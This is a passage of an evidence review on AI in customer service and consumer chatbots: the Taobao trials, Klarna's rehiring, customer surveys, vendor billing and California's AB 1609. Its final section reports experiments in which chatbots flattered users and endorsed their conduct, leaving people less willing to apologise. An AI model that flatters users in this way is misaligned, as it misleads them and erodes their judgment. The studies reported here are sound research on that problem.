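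Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba adjusted workers' pay for quality in the chats unsuitable for AI, but according to the paper, pay for the suitable ones depended on volume. The same rule applied after technical failures, so pay alone cannot explain the difference, but volume-based pay gave workers little reason to persist with a chat that seemed unlikely to succeed.

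The comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Customers in the frustrated group became upset partway through the chat, but the researchers matched the control chats on how they began, so many of the matched customers may never have become upset.

Workers who stepped in on their own judgement usually did so earlier, while customers were still fairly calm, and got better results, though they may have chosen chats they expected to save. If they did notice trouble sooner than the software, a company could gain from more socially competent monitoring without changing the system that talks to customers.

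### Why customers disliked the chats the AI finished

Weighted by the number of chats, those that the AI finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in Taobao's ratings. They lowered ratings more in total than the angry chats did only because there were four times as many of them. All of them would count as successes under containment, the share of chats that the AI finishes without a human agent.

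The researchers attribute these low ratings to the AI's communication style. The AI worked from the same standard procedures as the human agents, and its customers came back no more often than theirs, so it apparently solved problems about as well. If so, the difference in ratings must come from how it delivered the solutions.

This is reasoning by elimination, since Alibaba did not test two versions of the AI that offered the same solutions in different styles. Customers may instead have disliked dealing with a machine at all, or felt hurried. The AI may also have solved fewer problems than the repeat contact rate suggests, because the chats it finished alone exclude those in which the software or the worker intervened, while the matched control chats were not filtered this way.

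Another difficulty is that the repeat contact rate does not count customers who give up with their problem unsolved. Suppose workers solve 57 of 100 problems and the other 43 customers come back. If the AI solves only 50, and 43 customers come back while 7 give up, the rate is still 43%. Ratings might not reveal the difference, because customers rated only 17% of the chats in the study and those who give up may not leave a rating.

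Style is also hard to separate from understanding. In one chat printed in the paper, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI apologised, then said that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the customer had left a service fee out of the claim, and refunded the rest. A friendlier version of the AI's answer would have been no more useful, because the AI had missed what the customer was disputing.

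### Alibaba's decision to extend the system

Alibaba gave the system to all its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended. One day is very little time to analyse a trial, so the company may well have made the decision beforehand. That makes the rollout doubtful evidence that Alibaba cared more about speed than about its customers' opinion of the service. According to Tuck, the company had first deployed the system in May. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool that drafts messages for workers also went to everyone the day after its own trial ended.

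Alibaba could have watched the ratings during the trial and cancelled the launch, so it presumably saw nothing it considered bad enough to cancel it, and it may have seen no problem at all. Ratings fell by 0.412 points in the 5.8% of chats where customers had simple, standard requests and rose by 0.091 points in the rest, an average gain of about 0.06. Across all chats, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero, and a 3.2% reduction in duration. A company that cared a great deal about ratings but looked only at the average could therefore have approved the launch.

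Alibaba had also limited the AI to a small share of chats and assigned a worker to watch each one. These precautions suggest that the company cared about quality, although bad answers also cost it money when customers contact it again.

The low ratings would matter more to Alibaba if dissatisfaction led customers to shop elsewhere. The researchers did not measure later purchases, and they followed repeat contacts for only a week. Their results therefore do not show what share of the customers' dissatisfaction eventually affected the company's finances, which is *k* in the economic model.

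### AI that drafts messages for workers

Ni and colleagues studied the drafting tool between 23 January and 19 February 2024. The trial involved 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job, and the data cover about 2.56 million chats over eight weeks. Alibaba gave 2,895 of the workers the tool, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of these workers never used it.

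Access to the tool reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.042 points. The repeat contact rate, measured over three days, did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool gave workers no new remedies and no authority to go beyond the company's rules. Workers could use it to explain a refund decision but not to change one.

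The effects varied widely between workers. Among the fifth of workers whom customers had rated lowest before the trial, access to the tool raised ratings by 0.812 points. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.283 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. These results should be read with some caution, because workers with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, with or without AI. The comparison with control workers is meant to remove that effect. The increase in repeat contacts is less open to this doubt, because the researchers grouped workers by ratings rather than by repeat contacts.

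The researchers suggest that the tool disrupted the best workers' routines. Taobao's workers handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the tool spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, perhaps because customers wrote again when nobody answered. The researchers found no sign that these workers relied on the tool too much, since they used it less than anyone else. Top performers may have had less to gain from it.

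Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas had earlier tested a similar tool with 138 customer-service employees at another company. According to their *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company switched the tool on for employees at different, randomly chosen times between January and November 2021, and the data cover 256,934 conversations. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that employees with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages also scored higher for information, solutions and especially empathy, and customers' mood improved more during the chat. New employees gained the most, whereas on Taobao the lowest-rated workers did.

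The tool barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining about the same problem again. Many of these complaints came from faults in the company's operations, such as recurring delivery problems, which no message could fix. Ni and colleagues found the same limit on Taobao.

The tool could also backfire when a customer arrived from a chatbot that had failed. If the employee then replied very quickly, the customer suspected another bot, and a slower reply improved the customer's mood. This finding is less secure than the main results because the company had randomised access to the tool, not the speed of replies. Employees used the suggestions slightly less often after a chatbot had failed to understand the customer. They may have recognised the risk of backfiring, or they may have lost confidence in AI themselves, but Zhang and Narayandas could not tell which.

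The tool worked well when customers wanted to cancel a subscription. It helped employees find out why and suggest alternatives, and customers' mood improved markedly. The company benefits from keeping a subscriber. Some customers will have been glad of a better plan, but others may have been pleasantly talked out of a sensible decision, and a measure of mood cannot distinguish between them.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes that companies should resist replacing employees entirely because assisting them gives better results. The trial cannot support that advice because it compared employees with and without the tool and had no group of customers served by AI alone.

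In a companion study at a meal-delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI help improved the mood of employees who worked only in chat but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels (*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*). The researchers suggest that the tool changed the standard these employees used to judge the rest of their work.

### Newer models and voice systems

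Lu told Tuck that companies are still far from being able to fully automate customer service, and cited the payments company Klarna, which brought people back after replacing most of its service staff with AI. But her own evidence comes from a system built in 2024, and Zhang and Narayandas's tool is older than ChatGPT. Current models would probably have fewer of the technical failures that caused 44% of the AI's chats on Taobao to need a person, but it is less clear whether customers would like them better.

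In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial of a sales assistant called Javo, using newer models. It ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The trial needs careful reading because Tannenbaum founded the company behind Javo and reports no independent statistical review or advance registration. The visitors were also shopping or booking holidays, so few would have arrived angry.

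On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the site's own staff and others with Javo, which announced that it was an AI. Of those who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Average satisfaction was 4.42 with Javo and 4.43 with staff. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person. The visitors who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff, because about 8% of visitors offered Javo wrote to it, while 5.8% of those offered staff wrote to them.

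The near-tie is still notable given earlier results. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment on loan renewals in which Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as well as proficient employees when customers did not know it was a machine. Telling them at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

Another part of the trial comes closer to comparing a more socially competent system with a less competent one. Tannenbaum's company had trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial tested it against GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, in an identical chat window with the same tools. Visitors wrote their first message before either model had responded, so the two groups should be comparable. Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2 and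 81% for human staff. It also made fewer unsupported claims.

Javo was cheaper to run, at $0.06 per conversation against $0.14, though these figures exclude the cost of training it. Buyers do not always have to pay more for a system that shows interest in the customer. But the trial did not randomise the questions themselves, so something else in Javo's training may have produced the sales.

A sales assistant is also an easy case for social competence, because the shop earns money when the assistant finds out what a customer wants. The shop has no such reward for understanding a customer in a refund dispute. Javo's training rewarded replies that brought the customer closer to a purchase, but customers do not seem to have regretted their purchases, since they returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% on the same sites without an assistant.

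*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* summarises a call-centre experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), which found that voice AI reduced complaints in some cases. When the software failed to recognise what callers had said, more of them wanted to speak to a person and the results were worse.

In all these trials, someone other than the customer decided which service to offer. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, studied the customer's choice in online experiments with real incentives and found that people were more willing to use a chatbot if it performed better. So where customers can avoid a chatbot, a company that wants to save on wages has a reason to buy a good one.

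### Empathy on its own

Javo and GPT-5.2 differed in many ways, as did the AI and the workers on Taobao. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) isolates empathy, though in exercise coaching rather than customer service. The researchers compared three versions of a coaching chatbot: one with little empathy, a standard one, and one that followed a clinical model of empathy. A language model's scores of the conversations confirmed that the first version expressed less empathy than the others, and that the clinical version did more to interpret what people told it.

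Participants benefited from the greater empathy, even though they were poor at recognising it and did not necessarily prefer it. Some rated the least empathetic chatbot as the most empathetic. If customers are equally poor at recognising empathy, a company that chooses its system by satisfaction scores could pass over the one that helps them most.

The benefit may not carry over to a refund dispute. A coach works with the same person over a long period to change their behaviour, while a customer with a missing refund mainly wants the money. In the angriest chats on Taobao, workers expressed as much empathy as they did elsewhere, and customers still came back more often.

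## Surveys and company records in customer service

Customers in the Taobao trials took whichever service Alibaba assigned to them. When surveyed about what they would choose, most people say they want a person, or at least a way to reach one. Companies seem to have bought something rather different.

### What customers say about company chatbots

Qualtrics, which sells software for tracking customers' experiences, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. Its *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Its *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report* also places customer service 12 percentage points below the average AI task for convenience and 10 points below for saving time.

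Qualtrics calls the one-in-five figure a "failure rate", which is misleading. The label obscures the fact that more than four in five users saw some benefit, and the figure leaves out any customer who found the bot convenient but left without her refund. The comparison with other uses of AI is also uneven, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to do so, while many people who write to a company's bot have a problem and no other obvious way to reach the company.

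Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that doesn't sell customer-service software, is a more neutral source. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covered a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults, questioned by a research institute at the University of Chicago. Among those who recalled dealing with a financial company's chatbot, 42% felt generally negative about it and 36% generally positive. AI fraud alerts did far better, with 70% positive and 12% negative. An alert to check a $900 purchase in another city needs no conversation and no grasp of the customer's feelings, so people do not object to products simply because they are narrow.

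Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that companies using generative AI were easier to deal with, and 87% said it was essential that these companies offer a way to reach a human agent. People can like a fast bot and still want a way out of it. Customers who were unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

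### Sponsors and their questions

AnswerConnect supplies human receptionists to businesses under the promise "People, Not Bots". Its *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026) reports that 85% of 6,000 adults in the US, Britain and Canada would rather speak to a person than to AI. Verint, which sells automation, got results that better suit its business. Ballard's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* reports that 61% of customers prefer human agents, but 69% of those would switch to automated self-service if it could fully resolve their issue. That leaves about 19% of all customers who would still insist on a person.

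The two companies' results could differ without either having falsified anything, because they asked different questions. AnswerConnect asked people to compare a person with AI but left them to imagine how well each would do. Many had bad experiences to draw on, with 24% saying that AI support tools rarely resolved their problem and 10% saying they never did. Verint asked about a machine that always succeeds. Neither survey shows how customers would react to a bot that succeeds 65% of the time.

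Some of the answers are awkward for the sponsor, which makes them more believable. In AnswerConnect's survey, 31% named being on hold as the most frustrating part of contacting a business, and 30% named talking to AI. When asked what matters in a service call, 71% chose resolving the problem and 43% chose friendliness. Adobe, which sells marketing software, found that only 15% of consumers consider empathy more important than speed, while 56% consider them equally important. People may undervalue empathy in such surveys, as the participants in the exercise-coaching study did. Still, a company that read these surveys would conclude that it should prioritise solving problems over improving its tone.

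Headlines can distort a survey further. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) says that 70% of Americans think help from a real human should be a legal right. The figure comes from a Johns Hopkins University survey that asked 2,122 adults about medicine, courts, schools and benefits, so it doesn't show that people want the same right when they contact a shop.

### Why dislike need not change what people buy

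In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers (Gartner, 2024), 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor if a company was going to. Considering a switch takes no effort, but a customer who leaves her phone company has to compare tariffs and move her number, and may then find a similar bot at the next one. She also chose the contract for its price and coverage, probably months before she needed help.

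People often cite price and value when explaining their choices. In the Qualtrics survey, 46% chose companies for good value, the most common reason. Americans in the Consumer Reports survey gave lower costs and better service almost equal priority for improving their financial services (44% and 42%). But 34% saw lower costs as a main benefit of AI, while only 18% saw better service that way. Many customers apparently expect AI to make service cheaper without making it better, and some will accept that.

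Qualtrics argues that good service pays anyway. Customers who choose a company for its service report higher satisfaction than those who choose for value, 92% against 87%. That is weak evidence, because people who are happy with a company's service are likely to give service as their reason for staying. Qualtrics has a stronger argument in its finding that customers said they cut their spending after 47% of bad experiences, while only 29% said they told the company directly about a bad experience. These figures are self-reported and cover all bad experiences, including those that didn't involve AI. But if they are roughly right, a company can lose a good deal of business because of a bad bot without tracing the loss to it. In the economic model, managers would then act on a value of *k* lower than the true one.

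Some evidence supports the prediction that companies serve customers better where customers can leave. Qualtrics found the largest gains in satisfaction and trust in industries where switching is easy, such as fast food and online retail, and slower gains among universities and public utilities. It measured the whole customer experience over one year, so AI may have contributed little to these results.

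The closest evidence of revealed preference in these surveys is which AI people use. Gartner (2026) reports that customers with a service problem were about three times as likely to turn to an outside tool such as ChatGPT as to the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022. People who say they dislike AI in customer service may therefore mean the AI the company picked. The provider of an outside assistant has no stake in whether the shop gives a refund, but the assistant usually can't see the shop's records, and Gartner notes that customers still come to the company for anything that involves their account.

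### What service managers say

Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. In a separate Gartner survey in early 2026, service leaders reported putting a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, a larger share than in any of the nine other business functions surveyed. Only 24% could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

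People disagree about why companies buy AI anyway. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that companies use AI to do things they don't care about. CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators on behalf of a business coalition that "businesses do not want dissatisfied customers" and that they already offer features such as call-backs to avoid annoying them. Doctorow is in effect claiming that *k* is close to zero, and the Chamber that it is high enough to make regulation unnecessary. The survey of managers fits neither view well. Three-quarters of these leaders can't show any financial return, though a company that cared only about cutting costs would presumably want to see the savings. Executives are also pressing the service department, which they wouldn't need to do if the company cared mainly about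 its customers.

### Klarna and other companies that changed course

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By Klarna's account, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and resolving an issue took under two minutes on average instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

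The fall in repeat inquiries was the most impressive of these claims, since that measure is harder to manipulate than containment. But Klarna had not run a randomised trial, and it was promoting its technology to investors. The comparison of two minutes with 11 also overstates the assistant's advantage if the simple questions went to the assistant and the long disputes to people. People still handled a third of the chats, so Klarna had never tried to run its service on AI alone.

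In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with lower quality. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Klarna began recruiting human representatives again. Klarna expanded its use of AI at the same time, although many commentators took the recruitment as a retreat from it. Late in 2025 the company put the work of its AI assistant at that of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and its savings at $60 million. Siemiatkowski also described human service as a "VIP thing", which suggests that he sees it as a mark of quality for valued customers.

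Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more clearly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that its assessment had been wrong. It had apparently counted the calls the bot handled without looking closely enough at the remaining work. The union had taken the dispute to a workplace tribunal, so concern for callers may not have been the bank's only reason for reversing the decision.

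Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other jobs. Salesforce sells the same agents to other businesses, so it has a reason to present its own support department as a success.

One explanation for the reversals is that companies did not know everything their employees had been doing. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers overlook "invisible work" outside the job description, such as sensing people's moods. If so, companies had been paying for social competence through wages without budgeting for it separately, and learned its value only after they removed it.

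### How common reversals are

Nobody has a reliable count of companies that rehired after AI layoffs. Bussewitz reports that the number is hard to know, partly because companies that announce job cuts to please shareholders prefer to rehire quietly. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gathers the available figures under a subheading about studies finding "up to 50%" of companies rehiring or expressing regret, but the article's figures of about half are predictions. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, and Gartner predicted that half of the businesses that cut service jobs would refill them by 2027.

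The best survey figure comes from Robert Half, a staffing company with an interest in rehiring. About 29% of the companies it surveyed had rehired people for the same roles they had eliminated. The rate was highest in finance, at 44%, and lower in customer support.

Large staff cuts were never the norm in customer service. Only 20% of the 321 leaders in Gartner's October 2025 survey (about 64) had reduced their staff while adopting AI. If Gartner's prediction held for this group, about 32 would rehire, or one in ten of those surveyed. The other 80% have no cuts to reverse, and their decisions are better evidence about the market than Klarna's, although they attract much less attention.

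### How suppliers charge, and what they gain from

A vendor's contract affects how much its bot does for customers. Traditionally, vendors charge per seat, a monthly fee for each employee who uses the software. A vendor paid this way loses income if AI replaces those employees, so it benefits more from tools that help them, like the one that drafted messages on Taobao. Other vendors charge per conversation, as Salesforce did when it launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation. Others charge per resolved case, as Fin does at $0.99. These contracts appeal to buyers who can't yet show a return, because the buyers seem to pay only for success.

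The difficulty is that the vendor normally defines what counts as a resolved case, and its software applies the definition. The customer may never learn that this judgement was made. Under Fin's and Microsoft's rules, a customer's silence can count as a resolution.

Suppose 1,000 customers bring problems to a bot in a month. The bot solves 500 of the problems and hands 300 to employees. The other 200 customers give up without saying so. The vendor charges $1 for each event that is billable under its contract. The table shows what the vendor earns now and what it would earn if it improved the bot so that those 200 customers either got a solution or reached an employee. All the figures are invented.

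| Contract | Now | Bot solves the 200 cases | Bot hands the 200 to employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Per resolved case, silence counts | $700 | $700 | $500 |
| Per resolved case, customer must confirm | $500 | $700 | $500 |

If a contract counts a customer's silence as a resolution, the vendor is paid even when customers leave quietly with their problems unsolved. It earns nothing extra by solving those problems, and it loses money if it passes the customers to someone who could help. If the contract requires confirmation, the vendor earns $200 by solving these customers' problems and loses nothing by handing them over. Vendors can fairly object that many satisfied customers close the window without confirming anything, so the vendor would often go unpaid for good work. Payment per conversation doesn't depend on whether the vendor solves the problem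 or hands it over, but the vendor is paid again when a customer returns with the same problem.

The buyer can correct some of this by checking whether customers contact the company again through any channel, including the telephone, and by dropping a vendor whose cases don't stay resolved. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, a large supplier, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. The buyer then doesn't pay for both the bot and the employee. But the vendor now earns nothing when an employee takes over, so it still has a reason to keep the customer talking to the bot.

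### When the law makes the company answer

Liability can raise *k*, as in an early case against Air Canada, decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

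The sum is trivial to an airline, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle matters more. A company that is liable for its bot's false statements has a reason to buy an accurate bot, and also a reason to buy one that says very little. Liability can therefore favour a socially minimal product, such as a menu that only displays the refund policy. The menu will never invent a discount, though it also won't work out what a grieving customer needs.

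California's law deals with the opposite fault, a chatbot that keeps customers from reaching a person. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the law's text, which the governor approved on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, such a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day for an agent to contact them. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It may not present its chatbot as human.

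The law is weaker than the legal right to bypass chatbots described in Doctorow's title. Customers cannot sue under it. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. Free services are exempt, as are most hospital communications, consumer reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's existing service rules. A company that had no customer telephone line on 1 January 2027 does not have to create one, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent some other way.

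Companies had fought over the time limit. Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, first proposed five minutes, and lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech. The Chamber's coalition argued that complex cases take longer and that fixed time limits would produce bad results. The appointment option addresses part of that objection, but the customer may have to wait until the next day.

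If the law works, it removes the main saving from a bad bot. In the earlier comparison of two bots, the cheap one cost the company less overall because 30,000 customers a month gave up before reaching an employee. If all of them got through, the more competent bot would cost less. But the law does not require the person who answers to have any authority to fix the problem, so a company could also comply by keeping the cheap bot and hiring cheap agents who read from the same script. According to PYMNTS, Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their AI products, which makes it easier for companies to buy software that helps them comply.

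### A division of labour

These records suggest a division of labour, in which bots take the simple cases and people take the hard ones, rather than a return to human service. Klarna has moved in that direction, and most service departments in Gartner's survey added AI without cutting staff. Qualtrics recommends the same split, as does *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain & Company. Bain reports that US bank and telecoms customers give average scores of 40 to 50 to simple digital transactions, and near or below zero to some complex ones. It attributes the low scores to people accepting a refusal from an employee but not from a machine. That may well be true, but Bain does not test it. The scores also cover apps and websites, so a confusing login page could account for some of the low ones.

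People may handle a smaller share of customer service in future. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports that Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, expects chatbots to handle 80% of digital service contacts within five years. He has a commercial interest in that forecast because Zendesk sells chatbots, but newer models will surely take over some cases that now need a person. If human service becomes the "VIP thing" that Siemiatkowski described, access to a person will depend on what customers pay as well as on the problem they have, and an angry customer on the cheapest plan may get a chatbot.

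Companies and customers also disagree about which cases need a person. A shop would class the return of a coat as a simple case, yet Adobe found that 60% of people wanted human help when returning an item and only 36% were open to a chatbot. A simple case can also become an emotional one, as when a customer whose refund never arrived asks a routine question and reads the same answer three times. By then, judging from Alibaba's trial, an employee will have trouble winning her back. The bot has to recognise the dispute in her first message and pass it on, so even a cheap bot meant for routine cases needs some social competence.

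## Experiments and usage records from consumer chatbots

Unlike the customer with the missing refund, who had to use whatever bot the shop had bought, a subscriber to a consumer chatbot picks the product herself and can cancel it next month. The company's income should therefore depend much more closely on what she gets out of it, so *k* should be high in the economic model. If people value being understood, companies should find it easiest to profit from understanding them in the consumer chatbot market.

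The market is an imperfect test of a chatbot's social competence. Many people use free versions, and subscribers may judge a chatbot by how its answers make them feel, long before they learn whether its advice was good. A company could win them over by understanding them, sounding warm or agreeing with them. Unlike sales figures, experiments can separate these explanations.

Many people already use chatbots for personal matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% of whom said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. They mostly used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used AI designed for companionship.

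### A chatbot that flatters more than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, discuss the decision with an ordinary chatbot, or discuss it with a version that the researchers had instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes, and each participant used both versions.

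The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. The share was 77% in the more sycophantic version.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future decision. The researchers also varied the underlying model, using either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or its older GPT-4o.

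| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

Participants had some reason to answer the last question honestly, because the researchers acted on the choices of a random 1% of them. The effects of sycophancy are tiny. The effect on reuse is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to almost no change. The results are still informative, because the effects should have been positive if users really wanted flattery.

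Participants were also right to find the more sycophantic version less useful. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the ordinary chatbot than if they decided alone, and the chat made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic version, the change was indistinguishable from zero. That version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart.

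To see what companies are selling, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. About 73% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the exaggerated version. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no trend since 2024. Companies evidently could sell more flattering chatbots but have chosen not to. Either weak demand or fear of bad publicity would explain this.

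The comparison covered only each model's first reply, with no information about the user beyond the message. A consumer product may also store information about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested the effect of such information on 14 models. They report that placing a profile of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement when the situation calls for a correction, by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot could therefore become more sycophantic as it accumulates information about a user, even if the underlying model stays the same.

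### A chatbot that disapproves

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, in which participants preferred the AI that took their side.

In the most realistic experiment, reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as having left somebody out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the agreeable version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, their trust in it 8 to 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than people who talked to the disapproving version. They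 were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

The other two experiments used scenarios from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, read a single reply and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They again preferred replies that took their side. About 50% of those who read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

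One of these experiments separated the effect of agreement from that of a warm tone. The researchers rewrote the replies in the casual tone of a close friend without changing their content. The friendlier tone had no measurable effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or on whether they would come back. Taking the user's side had a considerable effect on both.

Some of the preference for the agreeable chatbot may have been reasonable. Participants in the live chats were asked to discuss ambiguous disputes, so the disapproving version must have condemned some people who had done nothing very wrong, which is no more socially competent than excusing everyone. The written scenarios are better evidence on this point because their critical reply matched the judgment of the forum's readers.

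### Where demand peaks

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies compared different levels of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial products do, while the other version condemned them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot was close to commercial products, and the alternative was much more flattering than anything on the market.

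| How far the chatbot takes the user's side | Tested by | Users' response |
|---|---|---|
| Much less than current products | Cheng and colleagues | Clearly lower ratings than for the market level |
| About as far as current products | Both | The preferred version in both |
| Much further than current products | Conlon and Schwardmann | Slightly lower ratings than for the market level |

If this reading is correct, demand for chatbots rises as they agree more with users, up to about the level of agreement companies already supply, and then begins to fall. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly write that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point".

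The exact position of the peak is unknown. Neither team tested a chatbot that was more candid than current products but still tactful, which users might like best. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants saw both versions over ten decisions, while each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one. This difference could matter because flattery may be easier to notice and discount when people have recently seen a plainer answer.

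The peak probably also depends on the subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of choices between rival answers to the same message. In one of them, from Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on answers, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with no difference in the remaining 52%. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct.

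When a Chatbot Arena user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer rose to 23 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer led by about 2 points. The Arena's voters were presumably choosing what they liked, while the annotators may have been judging more deliberately. A company that trains its chatbot on choices like the Arena voters' is likely to get more flattery than one that trains on choices like the annotators'.

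This helps explain the difference between the experiments, since Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, while Conlon and Schwardmann studied mostly financial decisions. It also supports the prediction that sycophancy varies by topic. People can often check a tax estimate, but they can't easily check whether they were unfair to a friend.

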